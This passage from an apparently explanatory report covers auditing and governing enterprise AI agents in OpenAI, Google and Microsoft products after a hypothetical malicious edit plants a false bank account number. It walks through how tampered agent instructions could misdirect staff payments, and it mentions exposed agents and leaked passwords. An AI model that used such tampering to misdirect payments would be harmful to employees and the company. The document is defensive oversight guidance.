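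If the first complaint comes on the fortieth day, the log no longer covers the first ten days. The invented company could not use OpenAI's log to identify the people who received the first 96 wrong answers. The log entry for the bad edit would also be gone, although the version history might still contain the altered text.

The third step depends on the builder. OpenAI lists version history among the controls for an agent's creator, and doesn't say whether an administrator can republish a version of someone else's agent. If the builder has left, or made the bad edit, the administrator can still unpublish or delete the agent. It is better to unpublish first, because deletion is permanent and could destroy the versions the investigator needs.

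Republishing doesn't correct copies. People with permission to build agents can duplicate one as their own draft, and a copy made after the bad edit would keep the false number. The investigator should look for copies created since then.

Slack complicates the fourth step. A trace can identify the person who asked the agent a question in the travel channel, but everyone else in the channel could read the answer too, so the safest correction is a message to the whole channel.

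If somebody changed the number in a SharePoint document that the agent reads, the first three steps will not reveal the change, and restoring an old version of the agent will not undo it. The traces should still show that the agent used SharePoint, so the investigator can look there for the edit.

### The same investigation in the other products

Custom GPTs have had a version history since March 18, 2024, according to OpenAI's *GPT Release Notes*. A reply in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT Icon Image and Prompts Changing* says that each old version includes its instructions and uploaded files. An editor could therefore find the version where the account number changed and restore the one before it. OpenAI warns that if the GPT uses actions, someone may have to set up the actions' login again, so the advance lookup could stop working until then.

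It is harder to find out who made the edit. OpenAI's instructions for the version history don't mention editors' names, and Elastic lists a separate log for workspace agents but none for custom GPTs. It is unclear whether OpenAI's general audit log covers edits to GPTs.

In *Version history incorrect*, joukebyphoenix complained that most of the files in their GPT had disappeared and that a colleague was getting poor results from it. The version history showed many changes on January 10, which joukebyphoenix didn't remember making. A software fault, a forgotten edit or another person could explain this, and the date alone doesn't show which.

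An Enterprise or Edu company can still find the people who received the false number by searching conversations in the compliance system. Companies that need to investigate an old edit should save the GPT's earlier versions before the GPT is retired, because these versions don't move to the plugin and it is unclear how long they will remain available.

Gems leave less evidence for an investigator. Because a Gem is a Drive file, Drive records an event with the document type "gem" when someone shares one outside the company, according to DoControl, which sells software for monitoring such events. An investigator could tell from this event that an outsider had gained access, but not that an existing editor had changed the instructions.

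The Drive log may give a partial list of the people affected. Google (2024) announced that when Gemini reads Drive files to answer a question, the log records an event for each file. If this also applies to files attached to a Gem, an administrator could list everyone whose question made Gemini open the altered travel policy. The list would include some people who asked about hotels and never saw the account number. If the false number was in the Gem's instructions, Gemini could have repeated it without opening the policy, so the log would have no event for that file.

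Google also records how people use Gemini in its office programs. Its *Gemini for Workspace log events* mentions Docs, Sheets and Slides, and its *Gemini in Workspace Apps Activity Events* describes a history of up to 180 days. It is unclear whether either covers Gems. Google's *Introducing comprehensive audit logs for Gemini Notebook in the Workspace Admin console* (2026) describes more detailed records for a different product, covering users' identities, network addresses and the notebooks concerned.

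Copilot Studio keeps conversation transcripts in its database, where they appear about half an hour after a chat ends. An investigator could search them for the false number and see why the agent chose a particular tool or connected agent. Pluto doesn't explain whether a transcript names the employee who asked.

Companies may need to prepare in advance to find the edit. Pluto advises them to run queries on a schedule and compare the results with an earlier copy. For connected agents, its query returns the owner, the instructions and the date of the last change. The owner isn't necessarily the last person who edited the text, and the query doesn't return the old account number. A company with a copy from before the edit can see exactly what changed and restore it by hand.

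The person making these comparisons also needs enough access. Pluto found that the ordinary Environment Maker role doesn't let a builder read the instructions of a connected agent that a co-author has added. The owner of the main agent may therefore be responsible for answers whose source they can't inspect. An administrator can read those instructions.

Keeping more records can expose passwords. Pluto found that when an agent using computer use typed a password into a web page, the transcript contained the password in plain text. Support staff with certain roles can read every transcript in an environment, so a company that keeps transcripts for longer should also check who holds those roles.

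### Agents that are widely shared, unused or without an owner

An investigator can check an agent only if the company knows it exists. In February 2026, Microsoft listed ten common mistakes in setting up agents and provided searches that administrators can run in its Defender security software to find these mistakes.

Three of the ten concern neglect or careless sharing.

| Mistake | What the searches look for | What Microsoft recommends |
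|---|---|---|
| Sharing an agent too widely | Agents shared with the whole organization or across organizations | Limit the number of people a builder can share with |
| Leaving unused agents in place | Published agents unused for 30 days, drafts nobody has changed for 30 days, and unused tools or connections | Review the inventory and retire agents |
| Leaving an agent without an owner | Agents whose owner has a disabled account | Find a new owner, or quarantine the agent and delete it |

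Sharing an agent widely means more people receive its bad answers, though it doesn't give them the right to edit it. In a "Managed Environment", which has extra administrative controls, administrators can cap the number of people an agent is shared with. A cap of 100 would keep the hypothetical expenses agent from reaching all 400 employees, but if all of them travelled, 300 would be without an agent they needed.

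A published agent can do harm even if nobody is using it, because people can still call it and it may still have a working connection to payroll under its builder's login. Fewer people are likely to notice a change to an unused agent. The 30-day limit is only a rough guide, because an agent that helps staff with their annual tax forms could go unused for ten months and still be needed.

An agent without an owner can keep running and reading company data after its builder leaves. If finance changes its bank account, there may be nobody responsible for updating the agent, so staff could be given the old account number even without an attacker. Users may also have nobody to complain to.

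Departures are less of a problem with custom GPTs, because a workspace owner takes over a GPT when its creator leaves. A creator who later rejoins the workspace may automatically get the GPT back, so a company that rehires a contractor for an unrelated project should check whether this has happened. OpenAI's guides to workspace agents don't explain who takes over an agent when its builder leaves.

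The other seven mistakes Microsoft lists are agents that anyone can use without signing in, web requests that bypass approved connectors, email tools that could send data to outsiders, tools that run with the builder's login, passwords stored in an agent's settings, poorly maintained MCP tools, and agents with no instructions. In Microsoft's example, a help desk agent is connected to a company database, and its builder turns off the sign-in requirement because only employees are supposed to use the agent. Microsoft counts more than half of the ten risks in this one agent.

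None of the ten is a false statement in an agent's instructions or files. The searches can find an agent that has no owner or too many users, but they can't detect that somebody changed an account number in its text yesterday. A company still has to compare the text to find that change.

Such an inventory is also useful outside Microsoft's products. Token Security's *Hidden Custom GPT Security Risks & How to Find Them* introduces a free tool that connects to a company's ChatGPT Enterprise account and lists its custom GPTs, their owners and who has access. When custom GPTs are due to be retired, an administrator could use this list to decide which ones to check before migrating them.

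### How common these mistakes are

Microsoft says it repeatedly sees such mistakes at real companies. It gives no number of agents or companies, so the post doesn't show how common agents without an owner are. Microsoft also sells Defender, the software that runs the searches.

Pluto, which also sells security services, looked for a different mistake, leaving agents open to anyone with the link. It did a quick search of Shodan, a catalogue of systems reachable from the internet, for Copilot Studio's demo page and found three such agents in real use. This confirms that companies make the mistake, but we can't work out a rate without knowing how many agents the search could have covered.

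A company can use Microsoft's inventory to calculate the share of its agents whose owners have left. If four of its 80 agents have lost their owners, the share is 5%. It should count unpublished drafts separately, because many abandoned drafts would inflate the figure without affecting anyone's answers.

### Where a second reviewer matters most

Reviewing every edit delays corrections as well as attacks. Suppose the finance department moves to a new bank and the expenses assistant still gives the old account number. At 9.6 wrong answers a day, a correction that waits two days for approval costs about 19 more of them. A bad edit that nobody reviews and somebody finds after ten days costs 96. Five delayed corrections therefore cause as many wrong answers as one such edit:

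5 × 2 × 9.6 = 96

If the reviewer responds within two hours, it would take 120 delayed corrections to reach the same total. Because review speed matters so much, a company whose only reviewer is a busy administrator might do more harm than good by sending them every edit.

This comparison counts all wrong answers equally, which understates the danger of some edits. Money sent to the company's old account can probably be recovered, but money sent to a thief may not be. A change to a payment account deserves approval beforehand even if the wait produces a few more outdated answers.

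The same applies to edits that let an assistant do more, such as adding a tool that can change records, pointing an action at a new web address, switching a tool to the builder's login or turning off approvals. If the payroll agent redirects twelve people's reimbursements on its first day, restoring the old instructions won't return the money. A second person should also approve new editors, because an editor can make any of the other changes.

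Companies can check most other edits after publication. OpenAI aims to log 99% of events within 30 minutes, so a program could alert a colleague to new versions of a workspace agent. If the colleague checks each version the same day, a false number lasts a day at most, because corrections take effect at once. For Copilot Studio, a daily comparison could serve the same purpose.

Editors shouldn't decide which kind of review their own edits need, since a dishonest editor would describe a new account number as a change of wording. A program could instead require approval whenever an edit affects a number, a web address or a tool.

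The reviewer needs to know the correct answer. An IT administrator may spot a suspicious web address but has no reason to recognize a wrong digit in a bank account number, whereas the finance clerk does. The reviewer should also read the assistant's settings and files instead of just asking it a few test questions. In Antebi and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT caught every malicious GPT only when it was given the full configuration.

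That experiment and the changes to Grok support these priorities only indirectly. Neither shows how many bad edits a second reviewer would catch at an ordinary company, or how long staff would wait for approval. A company could measure both by timing each approval and occasionally submitting an edit that puts a harmless wrong number in a test assistant.

In an emergency, any editor could be allowed to restore the most recently approved version without waiting for approval, since somebody has already checked it. Older versions should still require approval, because a dishonest editor could use one to bring back an account the company has closed. Finance should hear about every restoration, in case the latest approved version is out of date too.

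Requiring a second person's approval also makes a stolen password less useful. An intruder with one editor's account could write the false number but would need the reviewer's account to publish it, as long as the product enforces the rule and the two people don't share a login.
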